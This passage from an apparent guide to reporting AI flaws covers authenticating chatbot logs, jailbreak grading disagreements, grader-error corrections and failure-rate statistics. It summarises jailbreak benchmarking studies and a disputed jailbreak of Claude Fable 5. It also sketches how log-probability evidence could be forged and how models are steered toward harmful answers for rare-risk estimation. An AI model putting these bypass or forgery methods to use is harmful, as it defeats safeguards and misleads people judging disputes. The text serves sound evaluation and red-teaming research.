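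Outsiders usually can't inspect these logs, so they have to trust the provider when it denies that its model produced an answer. In June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and published example outputs. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not generated some of the outputs, and that others contained only general information that was already public. The article gives no log entry or other evidence for the denial, so readers can't tell from it whether Fable 5 generated the disputed outputs.

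Courts face the same difficulty. Xing and colleagues discuss *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the plaintiffs submitted conversation records as evidence that a chatbot had contributed to harm. To authenticate such records, courts rely on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody has altered the company's logs.

### Cryptographic proofs

A reporter can't prove what a server sent just by recording the internet traffic. Browsers and servers encrypt their messages with a protocol called TLS, and both ends hold the same secret keys during a connection. The reporter could therefore invent an answer and encrypt it as the server would have.

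TLSNotary solves this by adding a third party, the notary. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, explain that it works without any change to the server or permission from its owner. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a process of this kind:

1. The reporter's computer and the notary connect to the server jointly, in such a way that neither can complete the session without the other.
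2. The reporter's computer can read the messages, but the notary can't.
3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the transcript without revealing them.
4. The reporter reveals some or all of the transcript, and the developer checks it against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

A notarized transcript proves that the text came from a particular server, provided that the notary is honest. A reporter who secretly controls the notary has both halves of the secret and can forge the transcript. The reporter also chooses which parts to reveal and could leave out an instruction that caused the failure, so the developer should ask to see the whole request. A valid proof of one bad answer also doesn't show how many good answers the reporter left out.

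A notary also can't verify what happens beyond the server at the other end of the connection. In the Gemini test, it could have confirmed that an answer came from OpenRouter, but not which Google service had produced it.

The provider or an intermediary can also sign each request together with its response. *AEX* (2026) proposes such a system and lists what the signature doesn't prove, including which exact weights and hardware were used and whether there were hidden prompts. The signature can reveal that someone between the user and the signer altered the text, but if the signer is dishonest, it proves only that the signer signed it. A signature that also identified the served system would help to settle disputes like the one about Gemini.

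Xing and colleagues propose a system, also called VCT, that protects a user's whole conversation history. It keeps edited prompts and regenerated answers as separate branches. The hash for each question and answer is computed using the previous hash, so changing an early answer would change every later hash on that branch. VCT then combines the hashes of all the user's conversations into one value, which both the user and the provider sign. If either of them later rewrites the history alone, the other can show that it was changed.

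When a user shares part of a conversation using VCT, both sides sign that part separately. The recipient can check that nobody has altered it, but the user still decides which part to share. In a test with 21 KB of text, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed. VCT is a prototype, and a reporter could use it only if the provider adopted it.

A model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, can also identify it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that these numbers, treated as coordinates, fall on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the model. Someone who knows the ellipse can check whether a set of log-probabilities lies on it. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, a third party that knew the ellipse could provide evidence about who was right.

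The check covers each token separately, so a person could cheat by collecting genuine sets of log-probabilities from many harmless answers and arranging them in an order where the most probable tokens spell out a harmful sentence. Each set would pass, although the model never wrote the sentence. Some hosted models also don't return the log-probabilities the method needs.

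## Deciding which outputs count as failures

Once a reporter has saved every attempt, someone has to decide which ones are failures. The online shop's customer counted 14 failures in 200 attempts. Suppose those 14 replies gave another customer's whole order, and nine more gave only an order number that wasn't hers. Her failure rate is 7% if a stray number doesn't count and 11.5% if it does. She has to define a failure before she reads the replies, because otherwise she may choose the figure that helps her case, perhaps without noticing, and the developer may choose the other one.

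A grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Changing the grader can change the measured failure rate far more than running a new batch of attempts would.

### Three graders

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested three small open-weight models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3) with 50 harmful requests. They combined the requests with eight published methods for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and graded the results in three ways:

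- Keyword matching counted an answer as a failure if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A classifier, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, gave each answer a risk score. Anything above 0.5 counted.
- A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, followed written instructions. It decided whether the answer was a refusal, then rated how specific and how convincing it was, each from 1 to 5. An answer counted if it wasn't a refusal and the two ratings added up to more than 6.

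For one family of attacks, keyword matching counted 144 of the 150 combinations of model and request as failures (96.0%), the classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the model grader counted 4 (2.7%). This family was the most successful of the eight according to keyword matching and the classifier, and the least successful according to the model grader.

Nguyen and colleagues then read Vicuna's 50 final answers for these attacks. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only restated the request in English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, it wrote one garbled sentence describing such a letter. Keyword matching counted answers like this as successful attacks because they contained no refusal.

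The classifier differed from the model grader in more than strictness. For another attack, it counted no failures, while the model grader counted 56 of 150.

In a separate test, the team sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, with the original wording and a temperature of 0.8. A request counted as a failure if the grader flagged at least one of its 100 answers. The failure rate was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the model grader, although all three had given 0% when Llama 2 answered each request once. As few as 50 flagged answers out of 5,000 could produce the 100% rate. Some answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. A manual review put the rate at about 42%, but the reviewer had no written criterion, and Nguyen and colleagues call the figure informal. They also don't fully specify which answers each grader received, so how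 they selected answers may explain part of the differences between these rates.

### What the disagreement means

Keyword matching was clearly a bad test of harmful help in the 31 answers that only repeated the request. But disagreement between graders doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Both may be applying their own definitions correctly, or they may share a definition and make different mistakes. Someone has to read the disputed outputs to tell which is happening.

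*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested model graders on answers that were supposed to agree with a set of source documents. The researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer. When a grader flagged an answer that avoided the claim, it appeared to be a false alarm. The researchers reviewed 25 such cases and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 the grader had found a different error, in two the researchers' own label was wrong, and one was unclear.

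In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the criterion for a successful attack from the grader, which applies that criterion imperfectly. When the criterion comes from a company policy, they suggest thinking of it as an expert's ruling on whether the output breaks that policy. A precise criterion can still be useless. In their example, any computer could perfectly apply a rule that an output is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

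Reasonable criteria also differ on whether a model has failed if it gives instructions for something dangerous but the instructions wouldn't work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety graders, the human labellers counted such an answer as harmful because the model had tried to comply, but a developer worried about practical harm might not. Nguyen and colleagues point out that whether this counts as a failure depends on the type of harm, since harassment does damage whether or not it is accurate. Partial compliance also needs a rule, since how it was classified changed the results of Larsen's study of refusals.

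Published rates are easier to reproduce when the criterion stays the same. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and used each original paper's criterion. Their rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, with a typical gap of 5.7 points in either direction.

### Grader error when failures are rare

Even with a good criterion, a grader makes mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that a model fails on 1% of attempts. The grader catches 90% of the failures (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 2% of the good outputs (its false-positive rate). For 10,000 outputs, the expected results are:

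| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

If 1% of outputs are failures, and a grader detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable outputs, it flags 2.9% of all outputs, almost three times the true failure rate. About 69% of those flags are false, because there are 99 times as many acceptable outputs as failures.

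This grader's flagged rate is too high when the true failure rate is below 16.7%, and too low when it is above 16.7%, because missed failures then outnumber false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern for any imperfect grader that does better than guessing.

When an event is very rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can greatly inflate estimates of how often it happens. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views went to such content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the flags false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates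 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A grader that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would roughly double that figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Someone who knows both error rates can work backwards. The flagged rate consists of the failures the grader catches and the good outputs it wrongly flags:

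flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, the formula gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model graders. To estimate the two error rates, people label a sample of outputs that the grader has also judged. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the flagged rate and the error rates.

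The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose someone estimates the false-positive rate by checking 100 good outputs. They should expect two false flags but could easily see one or three. The formula gives a true rate of 2.1% with one false flag and −0.1%, which is impossible, with three. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a film catalogue was based on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

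Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into good outputs. With equal numbers of labelled failures and labelled good outputs, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that uncertainty about the false-positive rate adds about 2,000 times as much variance in this example as uncertainty about the detection rate. But reducing the typical error in the false-positive rate to 0.2 percentage points would take about 4,900 labelled good outputs. It would be easier for people to read all 288 flagged outputs and keep the 90 real failures. This removes the false positives, so dividing 90 by the detection rate gives the estimated total of 100 failures.

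The formula also becomes unreliable if the grader is barely better than guessing. The detection rate is then close to the false-positive rate, so the formula divides by a number near zero, which magnifies any error in the flagged rate. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the detection rate to be higher than the false-positive rate.

A grader can meet this condition and still miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect in agents handling transactions. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover the true failure rate from that result. A developer whose weak grader finds no failures in its logs therefore has little evidence that there are none.

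A grader's error rates can differ depending on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the rate at which a grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This difference is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the difference was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying the grader's error rates from one model to both can make the more accurate model look worse, with a confidence interval that seems to support the wrong ranking. A developer that measured its grader's errors before a model update should therefore measure them again afterwards.

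Many users of the formula have to assume that the grader's error rates on the labelled sample also hold for the rest of their data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. The grader detected 61 of 70 matching pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, rates close to those in the example above. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human comments, which the labelled sample did not include. They call the assumption plausible but untested. Dobi and colleagues avoid some of this risk by drawing their labelled examples from the same random sample they use for the main estimate.

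Pinterest corrects a count only when the false-positive rate is at least about a tenth of the flagged rate, or when the model's labels differ from people's by enough to look like a real change. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is 69% of the flagged rate.

### Labelling by hand

A reporter with 200 short answers can skip the correction, because people can read them all. For a larger set, people should label a random sample, plus the outputs on which graders disagree. They need a written criterion that includes examples of borderline cases and covers incoherent answers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters both judged 4 of 67 supposedly successful attacks incoherent.

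That study's blind labelling is a good example to follow. The raters worked separately and in different orders, and saw only the request and the response, not the model's name, the experimental condition or the automatic graders' verdicts. For a flaw report, the labellers also shouldn't know whether the reporter or the developer produced an output, or whether it dates from before or after a fix.

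Hiding the grader's verdict matters because people tend to go along with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community conversations, some of whom saw a model's suggestions. The suggestions changed the labels significantly, and the model's measured performance rose when it was assessed against those labels. A team that wants people to consider the model's verdict can reveal it only after the labeller has made a first decision, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026).

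*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that medical trials probably overestimate a treatment's benefits when the people assessing the outcome know who received it. A developer's engineer who knows an output came from the repaired system is in much the same position.

Blind labellers can still miss rare failures. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed one, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. Taking a majority vote of seven students made this worse, because each was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it. In a second experiment, on a labelling platform, 20% of the images to label were cancerous. People missed fewer of them if half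 of the practice images mixed in with the task were cancerous, though they also raised more false alarms. Mixing known failures into a batch of chatbot answers, and giving labellers feedback on those items, might also help them miss fewer failures, but reading text is a different task from judging cells.

At least two people should label each output, with a third to settle disagreements. Even experts with detailed guides disagree. For example, the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers about mental health for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. On a subject like that, two honest teams could report quite different failure rates for the same outputs.

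Agreement between two model graders is weaker evidence, because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety graders with 6,642 human labels. The graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some types of request. Their overall accuracy was only slightly better than chance, but the sample contained only answers that another grader had flagged. That left out most of the easy refusals, so the graders would probably do better on an ordinary mix of answers. One of the four, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. A grader's accuracy in one test is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

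Whoever grades the outputs should save each one with its label so that the other side can grade the same text again. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping the grader's version, instructions, settings and original scores, along with any results the software couldn't interpret. If the grader is a hosted model, it may change between the reporter's count and the developer's.

### Choosing the worst of many outputs

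Repeated attempts give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a tester sends a request 50 times and counts it as a failure if the grader flags any answer. If every answer is good, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰, where *f* is the false-positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a rate of 1% would make 39.5% of such requests look like failures. With 100 answers per request and the 2% rate from the earlier example, the figure is 87%.

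These calculations treat the mistakes as independent. If a grader always misreads the same harmless answer to a request, further copies of that answer add little, so the real effect may be smaller. But in the test with 100 answers to each request, a false-positive rate of just 0.7% could have produced the model grader's 50% with no real failures, if the grader had judged every answer. The manual estimate of 42% suggests that most of the failures in that test were real.

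A single flag after many attempts deserves particular suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that when software checks solutions to mathematics problems, a pass is more likely to be a mistake the more attempts the model needed to get it. A grader with a 2% false-positive rate would flag two of every 100 good answers on average, so one flag isn't evidence of a failure until a person has read the output. Thirty flags would be hard to explain by grader error alone, unless the grader kept making the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

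## Measuring how often the failure occurs

The shop's customer has graded the assistant's answers and counted 14 failures in 200 attempts. She can't know its exact failure rate, but she can work out which rates are consistent with her count. That range depends on how many attempts she made and how she spread them over wordings, sessions and days.

### The interval around 7%

Suppose that the true failure rate is *p* and that the attempts are independent. The share of failures in *n* attempts then has a standard error, or typical distance from *p*, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, the observed share *p̂* falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, contains every rate *p* that satisfies

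|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 14 failures in 200 attempts, an observed rate of 7%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2% to 11.4%. The standard error would be 1.42 percentage points if the true rate were 4.2%, and 2.25 points if it were 11.4%. In either case, the observed 7% would be about two standard errors from the true rate, which is roughly the limit for a 95% interval. If many people ran the same kind of test and each calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

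A simpler formula, common in reports on language models, uses the observed share to calculate the standard error instead and gives *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). For the customer, the result is 3.5% to 10.5%, which is close to the earlier interval. But for the developer's ten clean attempts, it is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten attempts are enough to prove the assistant never fails.

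In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such formulas on simulated results with a known true rate. With 100 attempts, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer attempts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For the customer's data, the two intervals are almost the same. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both.

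### What ten clean attempts show

If each attempt fails with probability *p*, it comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *K* independent attempts all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

A developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in *K* attempts when (1 − *p*)ᴷ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate. Solving for *K* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For a failure rate of 7%, this is 41.3, so the developer needs 42 attempts.

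| True failure rate | Chance that 10 attempts are all clean | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 7% | 48.4% | 42 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 2,995 |

A developer should plan for the lower end of the reporter's interval, because the true rate may be below 7%. At a rate of 4.2%, the developer needs 70 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

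The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no attempt fails. After *n* clean attempts, the 95% confidence bound is the rate *p* that would have had a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 100 clean attempts put the rate below about 3%, and 300 put it below about 1%. The approximation is rougher for short runs. For ten attempts it gives 30%, while the exact bound is about 26%.

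The developer's clean run is therefore compatible with any rate up to 26%, including everything in the customer's interval. If both tested the same system in the same way, they can add their attempts together, which gives 14 failures in 210 attempts, or 6.7%, with an interval from 4.0% to 10.9%. The developer's test has hardly changed the estimate. A hundred clean attempts would be strong evidence against the customer's figure, because even at a failure rate of 4.2%, a hundred attempts would all be clean only 1.3% of the time.

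### When one wording causes all the failures

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of failing. But the customer used ten wordings 20 times each, and some wordings may be much more likely to trigger the failure than others. If one wording failed in 14 of its 20 attempts and the other nine never failed, the evidence would be very different than if six wordings failed once each and four failed twice, even though the total is 14 in both cases.

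Survey statisticians have a measure for this, the design effect. It is the factor by which grouping increases the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts per wording, and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between wordings. If *ρ* is 0, the wording makes no difference and the design effect is 1. If *ρ* is 1, each wording either always fails or never does, so 20 attempts with it provide no more information than a single attempt.

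If one wording caused all 14 failures, *ρ* is about 0.68 and the design effect is 14. The 200 attempts then give only as much information about late-parcel questions in general as 14 independent attempts would. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 6.8 points, and the simple interval becomes −6% to 20%.

A negative failure rate is impossible, so the formula isn't suitable for so few wordings. Bowyer and colleagues found that with small samples, even intervals adjusted for grouping missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly did well. The customer can avoid most of the difficulty by counting wordings instead of attempts. One wording in ten failed, so the Wilson interval for the share of vulnerable wordings runs from 2% to 40%.

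If the failures were spread over all ten wordings, there is no sign that the wording matters, and the interval from 4.2% to 11.4% is reasonable. The failures in this example are spread more evenly than usual. If every wording fails 7% of the time, two or three of the ten will typically show no failure in 20 attempts.

If all the failures come from one wording, the customer can say that this wording fails about 70% of the time (48% to 85%), but she has no evidence of a systematic failure. She also hasn't shown that the other nine wordings are safe, since 20 clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. If the failures are spread evenly across the wordings, she can say that questions like hers fail about 7% of the time. That rate may not apply to other customers' questions, because she wrote all ten wordings herself and others may ask differently.

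*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST warns that the two need different error bars. If one wording caused all the failures, the customer knows the average for her own ten wordings to within about one point, but the average for all possible wordings only to within about seven.

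In another NIST example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and questions about whether an argument was logically valid. The models were more consistent on repeated table problems than on repeated logic questions, but their results varied more from one table problem to another than from one logic question to another.

Rewording a request can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They then estimated how likely several open-weight models were to answer each version harmfully. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but a 19% chance with the most dangerous of the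 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would change the probability less, but nobody had designed these rewordings as attacks.

### What this means for reproducing the failure

When the probabilities differ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ), with one factor for each attempt. The average rate is then not enough to predict what the developer will see. The table shows the chance that none of ten attempts fails.

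| How the developer makes ten attempts | Every wording fails 7% of the time | One wording fails 70% of the time and nine never fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times with one wording chosen at random | 48% | 90% |
| Once with each wording | 48% | 30% |
| Ten times with the worst wording | 48% | Less than 0.001% |

A developer that keeps repeating one wording could easily miss a failure that three attempts with the right wording would show 97% of the time. The reporter should therefore give the count for each wording and say which to try first. Without those counts, the developer should try every wording supplied before repeating any. It should also copy the text exactly.

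### More wordings or more repeats

For a fixed number of attempts, testing more wordings gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than repeating each wording more times. The next table shows the standard error for 200 attempts at an average failure rate of 7%, first when the rate varies a little between wordings and then when it varies as much as in the example with one bad wording.

| Wordings × repeats | Standard error if *ρ* = 0.1 | Standard error if *ρ* = 0.68 |
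|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 40 × 5 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 × 20 | 3.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 4 × 50 | 4.4 points | 10.6 points |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a similar effect on school mathematics problems that a program generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The size of the effect may be different for a flaw report that varies a prompt's wording, because changing a number in a template can change the problem's difficulty.

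Qiu also found that *ρ* is hard to estimate from only a few groups, and recommends a pilot with at least 15 groups. A reporter probably won't run a separate pilot, but a developer that keeps results from earlier reports could use them to plan its tests.

Evan Miller of Anthropic had brought the same statistics to a wider audience in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), when few evaluations of language models included error bars. The paper showed that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, attributes the tripling to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller measured it on questions that shared a passage.

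Miller also worked out when further repeats stop being useful. If the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third compared with asking once, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. Unlimited repeats would reduce it by only two thirds, because the differences between questions remain. Lowering the temperature is no substitute for repeats. In one of Miller's examples, it makes every question either a certain success or a certain failure, which removes the randomness within each question but triples the smallest variance that repeats could achieve.

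The one advantage of repeating a wording is that it helps show whether the wording fails nearly always or hardly ever, which a single attempt can't. A reporter with 200 attempts could therefore try 50 wordings twice each, then use the other 100 attempts to repeat the ones that failed. In the example with one bad wording in ten, two attempts at a bad wording would produce at least one failure 91% of the time.

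The reporter should use only the first round to measure the average failure rate across wordings, and only the second to measure how often each chosen wording fails. The second-round wordings were chosen because they failed, so including those attempts would inflate the overall rate. Counting the first-round failures towards the rate for an individual wording would make a wording that failed by bad luck look worse than it is.

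### When to stop

If a reporter only wants to prove that a failure can happen, it makes sense to stop as soon as it does. But the number of attempts up to that point gives a poor estimate of the rate. Someone who gets a failure on the fourth attempt might report a rate of one in four. If the true rate is 7%, the average of such estimates is

−*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*) = 20%

which is almost three times too high. A few people will fail on their first attempt and report 100%, while nobody can report a rate of zero, because everyone continues until they see a failure.

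Waiting for more failures reduces the bias, and an exact correction removes it. If someone decides in advance to stop at the *r*th failure and it comes on attempt *N*, then (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1) equals the true failure rate on average. If the customer had planned to stop at her 14th failure and reached it on attempt 200, her estimate would be 13/199, or 6.5%. The correction doesn't work for someone who stopped at the first failure, because it then gives zero.

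Reporting only the most striking part of a longer test has a similar effect. Suppose someone runs ten batches of 20 attempts at a true failure rate of 7% and reports only the worst batch. The chance that at least one batch has three or more failures is 83%, so the reported rate will usually be 15% or higher. A developer can create the opposite bias by making ten attempts, closing the case if none fails, and testing further only if at least one does.

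The easiest solution is to choose the number of attempts and wordings before starting and to finish the test whatever happens. Researchers call a written plan like this a preregistration. If the reporter runs out of money or reaches an account limit before finishing, the report should say so, though stopping for a reason unrelated to the results doesn't bias the count.

The failure that prompted the testing shouldn't be counted either. The customer saw another person's order by accident before she began her 200 attempts. Including that failure would barely change her result, but it matters in a short test. If one accidental failure is followed by ten attempts without a failure, the result is 0 in 10, and reporting it as 1 in 11 would suggest a rate of 9%.

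### Sittings and days

The customer made all 200 attempts on one day, so her interval covers only the random variation under that day's conditions. Attempts in one sitting can also share more than the wording, such as the account, the route and any stored memory. The shop's software might also store an answer and return it again, in which case several attempts provide only one independent result.

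For a test with equal numbers of attempts in each sitting and of sittings on each day, the variance of the overall rate is

*σ*²(days) / *D* + *σ*²(sittings) / *S* + *σ*²(attempts) / *N*

where *D*, *S* and *N* are the total numbers of days, sittings and attempts, and each *σ*² measures the variation at that level. More attempts on the same afternoon reduce only the last term. Suppose that the failure rate varies between days with a standard deviation of three points, and not at all between sittings on the same day. For 200 attempts on one day, the standard error is 3.5 points. With 40 attempts on each of five days it is 2.2 points, for the same number of requests.

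It's unclear how much hosted models vary in this way. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They averaged each set of ten scores and looked for regular cycles. They found no long-term drift, but attributed about 20% of the variance in the averages to daily and weekly patterns. Together, the patterns moved the score by up to 14% of the full scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the company's efforts to handle busy periods might be the cause, but they didn't test this.

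The evidence for cycles is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers tested 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so about four would pass by luck, and six did. The averages also varied about as much as they would if the answers were independent. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, which implies 0.082 for an average of ten independent scores, and the published results imply an actual value of about 0.083. Any real cycle was therefore probably small compared with ordinary randomness. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's average results on one task were fairly stable over five days, although it responded faster at the weekend.

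A larger change occurred in the Gemini test, where the acceptance rate through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% within two weeks. An error bar from the first day would not have covered that drop.

A reporter can check for such differences by splitting the test into several sittings. If the customer had made 50 attempts in each of four sittings, she would expect 3.5 failures in each, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Counts of 1, 3, 4 and 6 would be unremarkable. Counts of 0, 0, 1 and 13 would suggest something was different in the last sitting, and the overall rate of 7% would then be misleading. She should use every wording in every sitting, because otherwise she couldn't tell whether the wording or the time caused the difference.

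### Reporting the result

The most useful summary is a table with a row for each wording and columns for the sitting, the number of attempts, the failures and any errors. The customer could add that she made 200 attempts with ten wordings, both numbers chosen in advance, and counted 14 failures (7%, with a 95% interval of 4.2% to 11.4% if attempts are independent). If one wording caused all the failures, she should say so in the same sentence as the 7%.

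Official guidance supports most of this, although it was written for tests of a model's abilities. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends several attempts at each question, a standard error or interval with each result, and full logs. The paper doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) is also about benchmarks, so people reporting flaws have to adapt the advice themselves.

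### Failures too rare to count

A failure that occurs once in a million requests would happen about once a day on a service with a million requests a day. A tester would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Many requests have rare failures. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks, to five open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. With so many answers, a few false positives by the grader could inflate the 74% figure.

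They then estimated such probabilities with far fewer answers, using a technique called importance sampling:

1. They changed the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely. To do this, they added a set of numbers that represented the difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless examples.
2. They collected answers from this altered model and graded them.
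3. They gave each harmful answer a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. They added up the weights and divided by the total number of answers.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives the same answer once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

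In practice the weights vary, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore looked for an altered model that stayed close to the original, for example by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They couldn't check the smallest estimates this way, since a failure with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't appear in 10,000 answers.

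The method requires the model's weights, so an outside reporter can't use it on a hosted model, but the developer can. The tests covered single questions to models that don't write out their reasoning first. Extending the method to long conversations would also require a model of what the user writes next.

### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may instead want to know how likely the worst of the many requests users will send is to cause the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from a much smaller set of requests. They measure the probability of the behaviour for each request, then study how the highest probabilities increase as the set grows.

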